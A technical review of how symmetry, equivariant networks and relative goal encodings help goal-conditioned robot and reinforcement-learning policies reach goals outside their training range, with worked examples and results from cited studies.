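# Symmetry and equivariance in generalizing to goals outside the training range

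## Goals outside the training range and the meaning of symmetry

A goal-conditioned agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts to reach a goal it is given. For example, it might move a robot's hand to different points on a table or walk a simulated body to different places in a maze. Engineers usually train the agent on goals from a limited region, and it often fails on goals outside that region, even when a person would see the same task moved slightly to one side. Symmetry can help because if a task stays the same when everything in it shifts, turns or trades places, a skill learned in one position can be applied in others. Researchers have tried to use symmetry by describing goals relative to the agent, building the symmetry into a neural network, learning from data how goals relate to each other, and storing successor features, which are totals of the features an agent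 expects to encounter.

Jung, Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Flow Policy*, trained a robot arm to pick up a black mug and set it on a green plate. Human operators steered the arm through 127 demonstrations, all with the plate in one part of the workspace. A standard imitation policy, which copies the demonstrations and takes the plate's position as its goal, succeeded in 86% of trials with the plate in that part and 18% with the plate elsewhere. It often failed to grasp the mug, although the mug had not moved. The network receives the plate's coordinates at every step, so unfamiliar coordinates can disrupt the grasp as easily as the placing.

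The robot results come from a single training run, but success also dropped in simulation. Across seven simulated settings, average success fell from 91% to 30% when the policy used camera images and from 93% to 43% when it received the simulator's exact state, so poor vision explains only part of the loss. These are failures of competence, not goal misgeneralisation, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as competent pursuit of an unintended goal on unfamiliar inputs.

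### Policies, values and relabelled goals

A goal-conditioned policy π(s, g) takes the current state s and a goal g and outputs an action, or a probability for each possible action. The state might consist of joint angles and object positions. The goal can be a complete state, a single property such as where a mug should end up, or a condition that many states satisfy. For example, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses a video game in which one goal is to collect a piece of wood and another is to stand next to a tree.

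The mug policy learned by copying demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards instead, and the central quantity is the value function V(s, g), the total reward an agent in state s can expect while pursuing goal g, with later rewards counting for less. If the agent earns 1 on reaching the goal and nothing before, each extra step multiplies the value by a discount factor slightly below 1, so V measures how close the goal is for an agent that behaves well. The agent can use V to act by moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value. A related function, Q(s, a, g), scores each action a directly.

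Earlier systems kept a separate value function for each goal and had no estimate for any other goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed a single network that takes both the state s and the goal g as inputs. This network returns a value for any goal it is given, but the value may be inaccurate.

Early in training, an agent rarely earns a reward for reaching a particular goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gave the remedy that most later work uses. It uses the example of a hockey player who misses the net on the right, but would have scored with the same shot if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight relabelling stores the episode again, replacing the goal the agent was pursuing with one it did reach, and recomputes the rewards. This is valid because the goal affects what the agent does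 but not how the world responds, so the recorded movements remain accurate under any other goal. In a puzzle where the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target string, a standard learner could handle strings of up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised the limit to 50.

The technique is still the most common form of relabelling, according to Matthews and colleagues, who give the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist and so also shows how to reach the dentist. But the substitute goals come from places the agent has visited, so relabelling fills in that territory without extending it. Pinneri, Bechtle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Equivariant Data Augmentation for Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, in the extreme case where every recorded trajectory ends at one central point, relabelling leaves the spread of goals unchanged.

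### Three kinds of new goal

The training range is the set of state-goal pairs that can occur in training. A goal the agent has never pursued can relate to this range in three ways.

A new goal may lie between trained goals. If the demonstrations had the plate at 30 and at 40 centimetres, a plate at 35 is new only in a weak sense, and neural networks usually generalize to it. Schaul and colleagues tested this case in a gridworld room of seven by seven cells. They trained a network on a random half of the possible goals, and its values for the other half were good enough to be useful. Because the trained goals were a random half, almost every held-out goal was close to a trained one.

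A goal may also lie entirely outside the trained region, like the plate in the mug experiment. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) call such cases out-of-support, meaning that test inputs fall with positive probability in a region where training inputs fall with probability zero. No training example constrains the network there, and they note that its predictions can be arbitrarily poor unless the designer adds further knowledge of the problem.

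The remaining possibility is a new combination of familiar parts, which Netanyahu and colleagues call out-of-combination. The state and the goal each occur in training, but never together. In an example from *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024), the training data include state 2 and state 4, but no recorded trajectory leads from one to the other. Many papers, including *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), call this stitching because the agent has to join pieces of separate trajectories. Schaul and colleagues found that networks do this fairly well. In a two-room gridworld, networks trained on about a quarter of all state-goal pairs behaved well on the rest, though not optimally.

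Whether a case is new therefore depends on the agent's state as well as the goal. Reaching a door from the garden is a new problem for an agent that has always reached it from the hall. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that train on nearby goals and then face distant ones. The start and the destination may both be familiar, with only the distance between them new. In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) treat the state-goal pair (s, g) as the input whose distribution shifts between training and test. A goal is out of range, then, if pairing it with the agent's current state gives a pair outside the training range.

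The definition covers both new combinations and goals from untrained regions, but the two differ in how an agent can recover. An agent that wanders from the garden into the hall reaches a state-goal pair it knows. When the plate is in an untrained spot, no movement of the arm makes the pair familiar, so the policy must act on unfamiliar input at every step.

A policy can sometimes reach goals outside its training range. Yang and colleagues trained policies to move a point on a plane, with goals mostly on the upper half of a circle, and tested them on the whole circle and on one twice as large. Copying clean expert demonstrations generalised well to the new goals, but copying noisy data did not. A cautious reinforcement learning method, which gives lower values to actions missing from the data, stayed in the upper half even with clean data. The best action in this task depends only on the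 difference g − s, and a policy that has learned this rule can reach any goal on the plane. Whether a network learned the rule depended on the algorithm and the data, since nothing in the network's design required it.

### The fourth room

Schaul and colleagues also made the best-known early attempt to generalize to goals in an untrained region. Their agent moved through a maze of four rooms, one cell at a time, in the four compass directions. One encoder in the network turned the state into a short list of numbers, another did the same for the goal, and a simple function of the two lists gave the value. All training goals were in three of the rooms, and all test goals were in the fourth.

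The trained network reached a policy quality of 24%, plus or minus 8%, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the optimal policy scores 100%. That was worth reporting in 2015 because a separate value function for each trained goal would have been no use in the fourth room.

Two features of the set-up made the transfer possible. The agent had already encountered the fourth room's cells as states, though never as goals. The two encoders also shared features, so whatever the network had learned about a cell as a state was available when the same cell appeared as a goal. Without either feature, there is little reason to expect the transfer. Training was also made easier because the researchers supplied the true values, so the agent did not have to discover them by exploring. The experiment is now of historical interest, useful mainly for showing how familiar a "new" goal can already be.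 The mug policy had no such prior exposure, because no demonstration included a plate in the held-out area.

Schaul and colleagues called this design partially symmetric. They also described a fully symmetric one for worlds in which every move is reversible, where the value of going from s to g equals the value of going from g to s. Swapping start and destination can therefore leave an answer unchanged. Shifts and rotations can do the same, and they apply much more widely.

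### An agent and a goal on a plane

An agent at (1, 1) on a plane with no obstacles should head east to reach a goal at (4, 1). Suppose we then move the agent and the goal together, first sliding them ten units east, then rotating them a quarter-turn anticlockwise about the origin.

| | Agent | Goal | Goal minus agent | Distance | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | east |
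| Both shifted by (10, 0) | (11, 1) | (14, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | east |
| Both turned by 90° | (−1, 1) | (−1, 4) | (0, 3) | 3 | north |

A group is a set of transformations that can be composed and undone. *Symmetry-driven graph neural networks* (2021) lists four conditions: two members applied in succession must amount to another member, one member must change nothing, every member must have an inverse in the set, and in a chain of three it must not matter which neighbouring two are combined first. The shifts of the plane form a group, and so do its rotations about a point. Shifts to the east alone do not, because none of them undoes another. A group can be infinite, like the rotations through every possible angle, or finite, like the eight rotations by multiples of 45° that Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) build into their networks in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement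 Learning*. A group's members need not be movements. For example, all the ways of reordering a list of objects, called permutations, form a group.

The orbit of a state-goal pair is the set of all pairs that the group's transformations can turn it into. These pairs count as copies of one another, and a larger group produces more of them. Under shifts, the orbit of the pair in the first row contains every placement with the goal exactly three units east of the agent. Adding rotations expands the orbit to every placement with the goal three units from the agent in any direction. With only the eight rotations about the origin, the orbit contains eight pairs.

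A function f is invariant under a transformation T if transforming the input does not change the output, so f(Tx) = f(x). *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) explains that such a function has a single value on the whole orbit. The distance column of the table is an example. *A Survey of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (2024) also introduces symmetry with the distance between two points, which stays constant when both are shifted or rotated together. On the open plane, the value function is invariant too, V(Ts, Tg) = V(s, g), because a walk of three units takes the same time everywhere.

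A function f is equivariant to a transformation T if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, so that f(Tx) = T f(x). The best direction is equivariant to rotation, since a rotation of the scene that turns east into north also turns a best direction of east into north. For a policy, the condition is π(Ts, Tg) = T π(s, g). Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

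What counts as matching depends on how the designer represents the action. If the action is a displacement, such as "one unit east", shifting the scene doesn't change it, as the table's second row shows. If the action is a destination, such as "go to (2, 1)", it must shift with the scene, to (12, 1). The robot policies of Jung and colleagues output absolute positions for the hand, so shifting the whole scene should add the same shift to every output.

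Both equations transform the state and the goal together, and whether they hold for a real task depends on the world as well as the network. Tangri and colleagues prove that, for goal-conditioned tasks, the optimal value function is invariant and the optimal policy is equivariant if the dynamics and the goal rewards stay the same under T. A wall on the plane could break this symmetry, because it stays in place when the agent and the goal move. Symmetry under shifts also does not cover the change in the mug task. The plate moved while the mug and the arm's base stayed in place, so no shift of the whole scene turns a demonstrated starting position into the new one.

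## Why a symmetry carries a learned skill to an unseen goal

An agent that can walk three units east on the open plane should be able to walk three units north without further training, because a quarter-turn changes one problem into the other. This works only if the world responds the same way after the turn, the rewards match, the designer knows how the turn acts on states, actions and goals, and the agent has learned the original problem properly.

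### Group-invariant tasks

The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward, and a discount factor γ. In a goal-conditioned task the reward r(s, a, g) also depends on the goal. Tangri and colleagues define a group-invariant task as one in which, for every transformation T in the group,

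P(Ts′ | Ts, Ta) = P(s′ | s, a)

r(Ts, Ta, Tg) = r(s, a, g).

Under the equation for P, rotating the state and action together also rotates the outcome, without changing its probability. The goal appears only in the equation for r, where it must rotate with everything else.

In these symbols, the result given earlier is that the optimal value is invariant and that an optimal policy can be chosen equivariant:

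Q\*(Ts, Ta, Tg) = Q\*(s, a, g)

π\*(Ts, Tg) = T π\*(s, g).

Here Q\* is the value of taking action a and acting optimally from then on. Tangri and colleagues prove both equations by treating the state and the goal as one larger state, ŝ = (s, g). The goal part stays constant during an episode, and T acts on both parts at once, so Tŝ = (Ts, Tg). This gives an ordinary MDP, and the two conditions ensure that T leaves its dynamics and rewards unchanged. The rest of the proof follows from a theorem about ordinary MDPs in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Walters and Platt, 2022).

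That theorem has a short proof. It begins with the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values available one step later:

Q\*(ŝ, a) = r(ŝ, a) + γ Σ P(ŝ′ | ŝ, a) max Q\*(ŝ′, a′).

The sum runs over the possible next states ŝ′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. Now write the same equation for the transformed pair (Tŝ, Ta). Because T has an inverse, it only reshuffles the states and actions, so the sum can run over Tŝ′ and the maximum over Ta′ without missing anything. The two conditions then allow us to replace the transformed reward and probability with the original ones, which leaves

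Q\*(Tŝ, Ta) = r(ŝ, a) + γ Σ P(ŝ′ | ŝ, a) max Q\*(Tŝ′, Ta′).

So the function that maps each pair (ŝ, a) to Q\*(Tŝ, Ta) satisfies the same Bellman equation as Q\*. That equation has only one solution, so the two functions must be equal. For policies, this means that if a is the best action in ŝ, then Ta is the best action in Tŝ.

### MDP homomorphisms

The theorem is a special case of older work, as Wang and colleagues point out. In *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ravindran and Barto (2001) wanted to shrink large decision problems by merging equivalent states. They used an MDP homomorphism, a map from one MDP onto another, usually smaller, that preserves the rewards and the probabilities of moving between merged sets of states. The map can relabel the actions differently in each state. They proved that every state-action pair has the same optimal value as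 its image in the smaller problem, and that an optimal policy for the smaller problem remains optimal when translated back, a step they call lifting. They also showed that any group of symmetries produces a homomorphism.

One example is a gridworld of 25 cells with the goal in the north-east corner. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through that corner swaps north with east and south with west. Going east from a cell below the diagonal is equivalent to going north from its mirror image, so merging mirror images leaves 15 cells to solve.

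The example also shows why the theorem guarantees only that some optimal policy is equivariant. In a cell on the diagonal, north and east are equally good. A policy that always goes north from there is optimal, but it isn't equivariant, because the reflection leaves the cell in place and turns north into east. Ravindran and Barto's lifted policy divides the probability evenly between the two actions, so it is equivariant.

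They then moved the goal to the south-east corner. The new problem is the old one with the grid flipped top to bottom and north and south swapped, so relabelling a policy for one corner gives a policy for the other. This transfers the policy to a new goal, but the flip connects two separate tasks. When the goal is part of the state, as in the proof by Tangri and colleagues, the flip becomes a symmetry of one larger task, and a single equivariant policy can work for both corners.

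van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. They showed that lifted policies for a problem with group symmetries are equivariant, so a network that respects the homomorphism has to be equivariant too. In one of their tasks a cart balances a pole, and a pole falling to the left calls for the mirror image of the response to a pole falling to the right. Their networks learned faster than standard ones on this task, on a gridworld and on the video game Pong. The experiments measured the speed of learning on the training task, so they show that the symmetry is useful but not that it extends a skill to untrained goals.

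### The coverage rule

Suppose an equivariant policy π chooses an optimal action for every state-goal pair in its training range. For a new pair (Ts, Tg), where (s, g) is in that range, equivariance requires the action T π(s, g). Since π(s, g) is optimal for (s, g), the theorem implies that T π(s, g) is optimal for (Ts, Tg). The policy therefore acts optimally on the whole orbit of the training range.

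This covers only one action, and reaching a goal usually takes many. Each step puts the agent in a new state, where the policy must again choose correctly. An equivariant policy that is right on the training range also reaches goals from state-goal pairs in the orbit of that range, provided every pair the agent meets on the way is in the orbit too. Different steps can rely on different transformations.

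*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) proves a matching result about whole journeys for an agent that plans with a learned model of its world. From a transformed start, an equivariant planner chooses the transformed action, which leads to the transformed next state. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the entire journey is a transformed copy of the original. If the original journey stayed inside the training range, the copy stays inside the orbit.

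Equivariance alone does not generally determine a function's outputs on an orbit that contains no training data. Patel and Soltanalian (2026) prove in *The Structure Gap* that, for finite groups, two equivariant functions can agree on all the training data and disagree on an unobserved orbit, as long as more than one output is possible there. One can build such functions by making them identical on every observed orbit, giving them different outputs at one point of the unobserved orbit, and using the symmetry to determine their outputs on the rest of it. A network can still be right on an unobserved orbit, and some of the policies that Yang and colleagues trained reached goals on a circle twice the trained size. But a symmetry cannot explain that success if it does not link the new pairs to trained ones.

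### Quarter-turns and shifts

For example, an agent might always start at the origin and train on goals in the north-east quadrant, up to one metre away. If the symmetry group consists of the quarter-turns about the origin, a trained goal at (0.6, 0.3) has copies at (−0.3, 0.6), (−0.6, −0.3) and (0.3, −0.6), so training in one quadrant covers goals in all four. But quarter-turns don't change a goal's distance from the origin, so they can't bring a goal at (1.2, 0.6) into the training range. That goal lies in the same direction as the trained one but twice as far away.

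The condition on pairs met along the way matters here too. An agent heading from the origin to a goal in the north-west stays in that quadrant, and a clockwise quarter-turn moves both agent and goal into the region covered in training. But if something pushes the agent to (0.5, 0.5) while its goal is at (−0.5, 0.5), the two are in different quadrants and remain so after any quarter-turn. The rule does not cover this pair, although each position lies in a quadrant that the agent can reach from the origin.

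Shifts give a different kind of coverage. Suppose the starts and goals in training fill the unit square, in every pairing, and the group contains all shifts of the plane. A trip from (5, 5) to (5.5, 4.8) is far from anything in training, but shifting it 4.9 units west and 4.3 south gives the trained pair (0.1, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.5). A direct walk to the goal also stays within the orbit of the trained pairs, because the remaining distance along each axis only shrinks.

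The rule does not cover a trip from (0, 0) to (3, 0), even though the start is familiar and the goal is much nearer to the training square. A shift preserves the difference g − s, which here is (3, 0). Two points in the unit square never differ by more than 1 along either axis, so no shift can move both points into the square. Distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to what a symmetry covers, because coverage depends on whether the pair has a copy in the training range.

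Adding rotations through every angle extends the agent's range a little. The longest trip in the unit square is along its diagonal, about 1.41 units, so the agent can now go that far in any direction, including 1.3 units due east, which shifts alone did not cover. A trip of three units is still out of reach. Enlarging the whole scene would turn short trips into long ones, but the actions would have to grow with it, and a body with a top speed can't take steps three times as long. The agent could go by way of (1, 0) and (2, 0), since each leg is a covered trip, but it would need a way to find those intermediate goals and chain the legs together.

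### How often the premises hold

The laws of mechanics do not depend on the choice of coordinate axes, so Wang and colleagues treat the physics of a robot gripper as symmetric under rotation. But Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* that real environments almost never satisfy the conditions for symmetry everywhere. In their example of a goal-reaching task, two agents and their goals are rotated by a quarter-turn. One agent's rotated action still works, but the other's runs into an obstacle that was not rotated.

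Gravity restricts the group more predictably. A tabletop scene behaves the same when rotated about the vertical axis, but not when tipped on its side. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (Wang, 2026) therefore separates the symmetries of a network from those of the dynamics. A network may be equivariant to every rotation in three dimensions, but on a table, where gravity and contact matter, its predictions carry over to new situations only under rotations about the vertical axis.

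Limits on movement can break a symmetry of the laws of physics. In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues let the gripper move up to 5 centimetres along each horizontal axis per step, and built in the eight rotations by multiples of 45°. The largest diagonal move, 5 centimetres along both axes, is about 7.1 centimetres long. Rotating it by 45° gives a move of 7.1 centimetres along one axis, which exceeds the limit. Wang notes in the paper on exact equivariance that square limits like these are compatible only with quarter-turns. Walls similarly break translation symmetry, so on a bounded floor the translation argument works only for trips that stay clear of the edges both before and after the shift.

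The reward condition is easier to satisfy because the designer writes the reward. A reward of 1 for getting within five centimetres of the goal stays the same under every shift and rotation. If the program instead checks each coordinate separately, the target region is a square, and a 45° rotation can move an agent from just inside a corner to just outside a side. A bonus for staying near a charging station also breaks the symmetry, unless the station is part of the state and moves with everything else. Chang and colleagues list reward design, dynamics and motor limits among the usual causes of broken symmetry.

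The designer also has to know what T does to each part of the input and output. For a robot arm above a table, a rotation about the vertical changes the horizontal part of a movement but not the vertical part, the commanded twist of the gripper or the opening of its fingers. Camera images are harder, because rotating an image produces the picture of a rotated scene only if the camera looks straight down. Wang and colleagues list angled views as a limitation of their method, along with images that include the robot's arm. The group also leaves some goals unchanged. If the goal is to stand next to any tree, a rotation yields the same goal, so it can help the agent with new starting positions but supplies no new goals.

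A computer could in principle search for the symmetries instead. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran show in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* that finding the symmetries of a fully specified MDP is about as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and links are identical apart from their labels. Researchers can therefore apply existing programs for that problem, which perform well on average, to MDPs. But an agent in an unfamiliar world does not have a full specification of it, so most work on equivariant policies assumes, as van der Pol and colleagues do, that a person can see the symmetry and write it down.

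Even a perfect symmetry transfers only what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. If an equivariant policy drops one mug in five when facing east, it will also drop one in five when facing north. Wang's paper on exact equivariance measures this effect in networks trained on a narrow range of orientations to predict how three-dimensional point clouds will move. The equivariant network was not very accurate at the trained orientations, with an error of about 0.43 on a scale where predicting no change scores 1, and its error was the same at every other orientation. The error of a larger network without built-in symmetry rose about seventeenfold at the worst of the unseen orientations.

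### Three ways to impose a symmetry

A designer who knows the symmetry group can build it into the network's structure, add transformed copies of the training data, or change the coordinates in which the network receives the task.

Building equivariance into a network means restricting its weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. If the matrices L and K describe what a transformation T does to the layer's input and output, the layer is equivariant when WL = KW. Transforming the input and then applying the weights then gives the same result as applying the weights and then transforming the output. Van der Pol and colleagues start from arbitrary weights and average K⁻¹WL over every transformation in the group, which always produces weights that satisfy the equation.

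A layer might receive a position x and output one score for moving left and one for moving right. A mirror reflection turns x into −x and swaps the scores. If the initial weights are 5 and 1, the reflected weights are −1 and −5, and averaging the two pairs gives 2 and −2. The scores are then 2x and −2x, which swap when x changes sign. Training can change the 2, but each weight remains the negative of the other. A stack of such layers, joined by suitable nonlinear steps, is equivariant as a whole, even before training.

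Data augmentation enlarges the training range without changing the network's architecture. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) describes it as averaging the data distribution over orbits, which means applying a random transformation to each example before training on it. Training may then include goals that were previously out of range. The network still has to learn the symmetry as well as the task. According to Wang and colleagues, this often takes more training and a larger network, and gives only approximate equivariance. Patel and Soltanalian distinguish augmentation, which samples points from an orbit, from an equivariant network, which is constrained on the whole orbit.

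The gap is widest for shifts. A program can draw a rotation uniformly from all possible angles, but no uniform distribution exists over all the shifts of an infinite plane. The designer therefore has to choose a maximum distance, and goals beyond it are again outside the training range.

A change of coordinates gives all members of an orbit the same description before the network receives them. Ravindran and Barto suggest this for their gridworld, where describing each cell by its position relative to the diagonal makes mirror-image cells identical to the network. Any network will then treat the two cells alike, without special structure or extra data. The actions must also be expressed in the new coordinates, because "north" in one cell corresponds to "east" in its mirror image. The program must then translate the network's output back into a compass direction.

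For shifts, the usual change of coordinates is to measure every position from the agent or from another point that moves with the scene. Designers can combine this with a symmetric network. In van der Pol and colleagues' gridworld, a predator chases prey on a seven-by-seven grid whose opposite edges join, so shifts are an exact symmetry. The network receives an image centred on the predator, so shifting predator and prey together does not change the input. The symmetry under quarter-turns is built into the network's weights.

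## Relative goal encodings and translation-equivariant networks

The simplest way to give a policy shift symmetry is to replace the goal's coordinates with the goal's position minus the agent's. If the agent is at (11, 1) and the goal is at (14, 1), the policy receives only (3, 0).

A policy with a relative goal encoding has the form π(s, g) = h(g − s), where s is the agent's position, g is the goal's position, and h is any function, such as a neural network. Shifting the agent and the goal by the same amount c leaves the input to h unchanged, because (g + c) − (s + c) = g − s. The policy's output is therefore exactly the same for shifts of any size, even before training. The encoding can also represent every shift-invariant policy. If π is shift-invariant, shifting both positions by −s doesn't change its output, so π(s, g) = π(0, g − s), which depends only on g − s.

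The policy's output also has to be relative. If the robot's controller expects a destination instead of a displacement, the program adds s back. Velocities do not change when the scene shifts, so the policy can take them unchanged, but obstacle positions must also be expressed relative to s. A policy that receives only g − s cannot steer around walls because it has no information about them.

### One absolute coordinate

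Suppose an agent in a corridor always trains with the goal g at the 1-metre mark, starting somewhere between 0 and 1. The right move from position x is g − x. Because g is always 1, the formula 1 − x gives the same answer on every training example. A network that receives both g − x and x can learn either formula, or a blend of the two. If we put the agent at 2 and the goal at 3, g − x moves the agent one metre forwards, while 1 − x moves it one metre backwards. Removing x from the input prevents the network from learning 1 − x.

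Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, found this weakness in a real robot. They fine-tuned a large pre-trained policy on 300 demonstrations of the robot putting a pen in a holder, all on a table 80 cm high. The policy received camera images and the hand's measured pose (position and orientation), and it output each movement relative to the current pose. They then changed the table height and counted successes in 30 trials.

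| What the policy received about the hand's pose | 72 cm | 80 cm (trained) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pose | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Pose corrected for the change in table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Pose with random errors of up to 5 cm in height | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Nothing, but with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row shows that a single coordinate caused the failures. Correcting it by hand restored every success, so the policy could already do the task at the new heights. More varied data helped much less. With the pose still in the input, demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm raised average success at 72 and 90 cm only from 0 to 12%.

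The form of the output mattered just as much. Without the pose input, policies that predicted the hand's absolute pose always succeeded at the trained positions and never at the new ones. The same happened with policies that predicted changes in joint angles. Those changes are relative, but they don't correspond to fixed movements of the hand, because the same turn of the elbow moves the hand differently when the arm is raised.

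Zhao, Lu and colleagues also moved the pen holder by 5 or 10 cm while leaving the pen in its usual area, which makes the holder an out-of-range goal like the plate in the mug experiment. The success rate was 0% with the pose input, 58% without it, and 100% when the overhead camera was removed as well. With the holder 20 cm away, the policy succeeded in 80% of trials without the overhead camera and in none with it. A fixed camera provides information about absolute position because a moved object appears in a different part of the image. Wrist cameras move with the hand, so their view close to the holder is much the same wherever the holder is. *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy* (2025) lists the combination of relative movements and a hand-mounted camera as one of its simpler alternatives to fully equivariant policies.

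### Choosing what to measure from

An agent-centred frame measures everything from the agent, or from a robot's hand. *UMI-3D* (2026), a system for collecting robot demonstrations and training policies on them, expresses the hand's planned movements and recent poses relative to its current pose. The policy can work out how fast the hand is moving, but not where it is in the room.

An object-centred frame measures positions relative to an object. The frame stays still while the hand approaches a mug, so every demonstrated grasp ends at the same coordinates, wherever the mug stands. *MirrorDuo* (2026) explains that applying the same shift or rotation to the hand and the object does not change the trajectory in the relative frame.

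In a task with two objects, a policy's input can fall outside the training range even when every coordinate is relative. Suppose that, along a line, the hand starts at 0, the mug is at 20 cm, and the plate is between 30 and 40 cm in training. We then move the plate to 60 cm. During the grasp, the difference between mug and hand runs from 20 cm down to 0, as in training, but the difference between plate and hand starts at 60 cm and never exceeded 40 cm in training. If the policy receives both differences throughout, its input is therefore unfamiliar from the first step.

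The designer can instead supply only the mug's position during the grasp and only the plate's position while the hand carries the mug. This covers the whole grasp and the last 20 cm of the carrying. It misses the first 20 cm of the carrying because in training the hand was never more than 20 cm from the plate once it held the mug. Someone also has to decide when to switch frames.

The start and the goal can also define a frame together. Sevincel (2026), in *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner*, trained a network to plan paths for a small sphere through a cube containing forty obstacles. The frame's origin is halfway between the start and the goal, and its first axis lies along the line joining them. The obstacles are expressed in the same frame. The start and the goal are then described by one number, the distance between them, instead of six coordinates.

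Sevincel tested the planner on 500 problems in 50 unseen environments. With ordinary coordinates, 14.6% of its paths avoided every obstacle, slightly fewer than the 15.6% for a straight line from start to goal. Moving the origin to the midpoint between start and goal added 12.3 percentage points, and the complete frame, which also removes two rotations, brought the rate to 51.1%. The obstacles were new, but the starts and goals came from the same cube as in training, so the test shows how much better the planner learned within that region and doesn't cover goals outside it. Giving the network the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle at each point of the path helped more than the frame did, adding 40.0 points on its own, and the two changes together reached 79.4%.

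Relative coordinates do not always make a task easier to learn. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) compared movements described in a fixed world frame, the robot's frame and an egocentric frame, and the egocentric frame worked best. But *ActiveGlasses* (2026) found that a policy that received point clouds (sets of three-dimensional points measured on surfaces) learned more easily when it predicted an object's absolute trajectory rather than a relative one. This may be because the points were also in fixed coordinates, so the input and output matched. Adding the object's current pose to the input reduced performance, much as adding the hand's pose did for Zhao, Lu and colleagues.

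### Learning which shifts the world allows

Designers can also keep absolute coordinates and add shifted copies of the data, provided they know which shifts are valid in the environment. Pinneri and colleagues developed EDAS, a method that estimates the valid shifts from recorded data.

Pinneri and colleagues' first test used a simulated point mass in a flat arena. The data were 100 trajectories that started at random places and stopped at the centre, (0, 0). As in the corridor example, a policy that always heads for the centre fits all the data. The policy they trained did well on that goal and scored zero on others. Hindsight relabelling would not add new goals here, as explained earlier, although they do not report a score for a relabelled policy.

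EDAS first trains a network f to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then considers random shifts u, drawn uniformly from a range that has its own lower and upper limits for each number in the state. For a recorded step from s to s′ under action a, it compares the prediction f(s + u, a) with the shifted outcome s′ + u. If the shift is a symmetry of the dynamics, the two agree. The method adjusts the limits to minimise

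(average squared error) − λ × (entropy of the shifts).

The entropy grows as the range widens, and λ sets its weight. Without the error term, the limits grew indefinitely. With it, the position limits settled at the edges of the arena and the velocity limits shrank to zero. This is correct because a mass moves the same way wherever it starts, but changing its velocity changes where it goes next.

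Pinneri and colleagues then added shifted trajectories to the data and trained a new policy with a standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from recorded data alone. The policy scored practically the same on the test goals as on the training goal.

The set-up made this easier. The check relies on f being accurate at the shifted positions, and the recorded starts were spread over the arena, so f had data from most of it and only the goals were missing. Shifting a trajectory doesn't lengthen it, however. No recorded trajectory covers more ground along either axis than the distance from the centre to a wall, so any success on trips right across the arena must come from the network's own extrapolation.

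The second test used a simulated two-link arm that moves in a plane. Its state consists of the shoulder and wrist angles and their speeds. Adding a constant to the shoulder angle is a shift in these coordinates, but in space it rotates the whole arm about its base. The dynamics stay the same because gravity does not act on this arm. EDAS allowed arbitrary shifts of the shoulder angle but no shifts of the other state variables. The policy's score had dropped on new goals, though not to zero, and training on the augmented data closed the gap. These rotations, like the quarter-turns discussed earlier, could not produce goals farther out than those in training.

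In a third test, the researchers added noise to the point mass data wherever x was positive. They also changed the objective so that the range widens only where predictions are about as accurate for shifted states as for the original ones. The method then strongly discouraged shifts along the x-axis, which would have moved data from the quiet half into the noisy half. The researchers report the learned limits but no policy score.

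EDAS chooses each coordinate's shift independently. If a state contains both a hand and an object, the useful symmetry shifts both by the same amount, which independent ranges cannot represent. Pinneri and colleagues note that more complex symmetries could need a more flexible distribution, and they tested only systems with a few coordinates.

### Movement primitives

Dynamic movement primitives use the difference between goal and start to scale a movement as well as to place it. A primitive is a set of equations that turns one demonstration into movements towards other goals. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, describe it as a damped spring that pulls the hand towards the goal, plus a learned force that shapes the path. For one coordinate y, with start y₀ and goal g, the equations are

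τż = α(β(g − y) − z) + (g − y₀) p F(p)

τẏ = z

τṗ = −κp.

A dot means rate of change, and z is the velocity multiplied by τ, which sets the duration. The constants α and β set the spring's stiffness and damping. The phase p replaces time, starting at 1 and decaying towards 0 at a rate set by κ. F is a weighted average of bump-shaped functions, and learning means choosing the weights that reproduce the demonstration. The learned force fades with p, and the spring brings y to the goal. If there are several coordinates, each has its own copy of the first two equations, and all of them share p.

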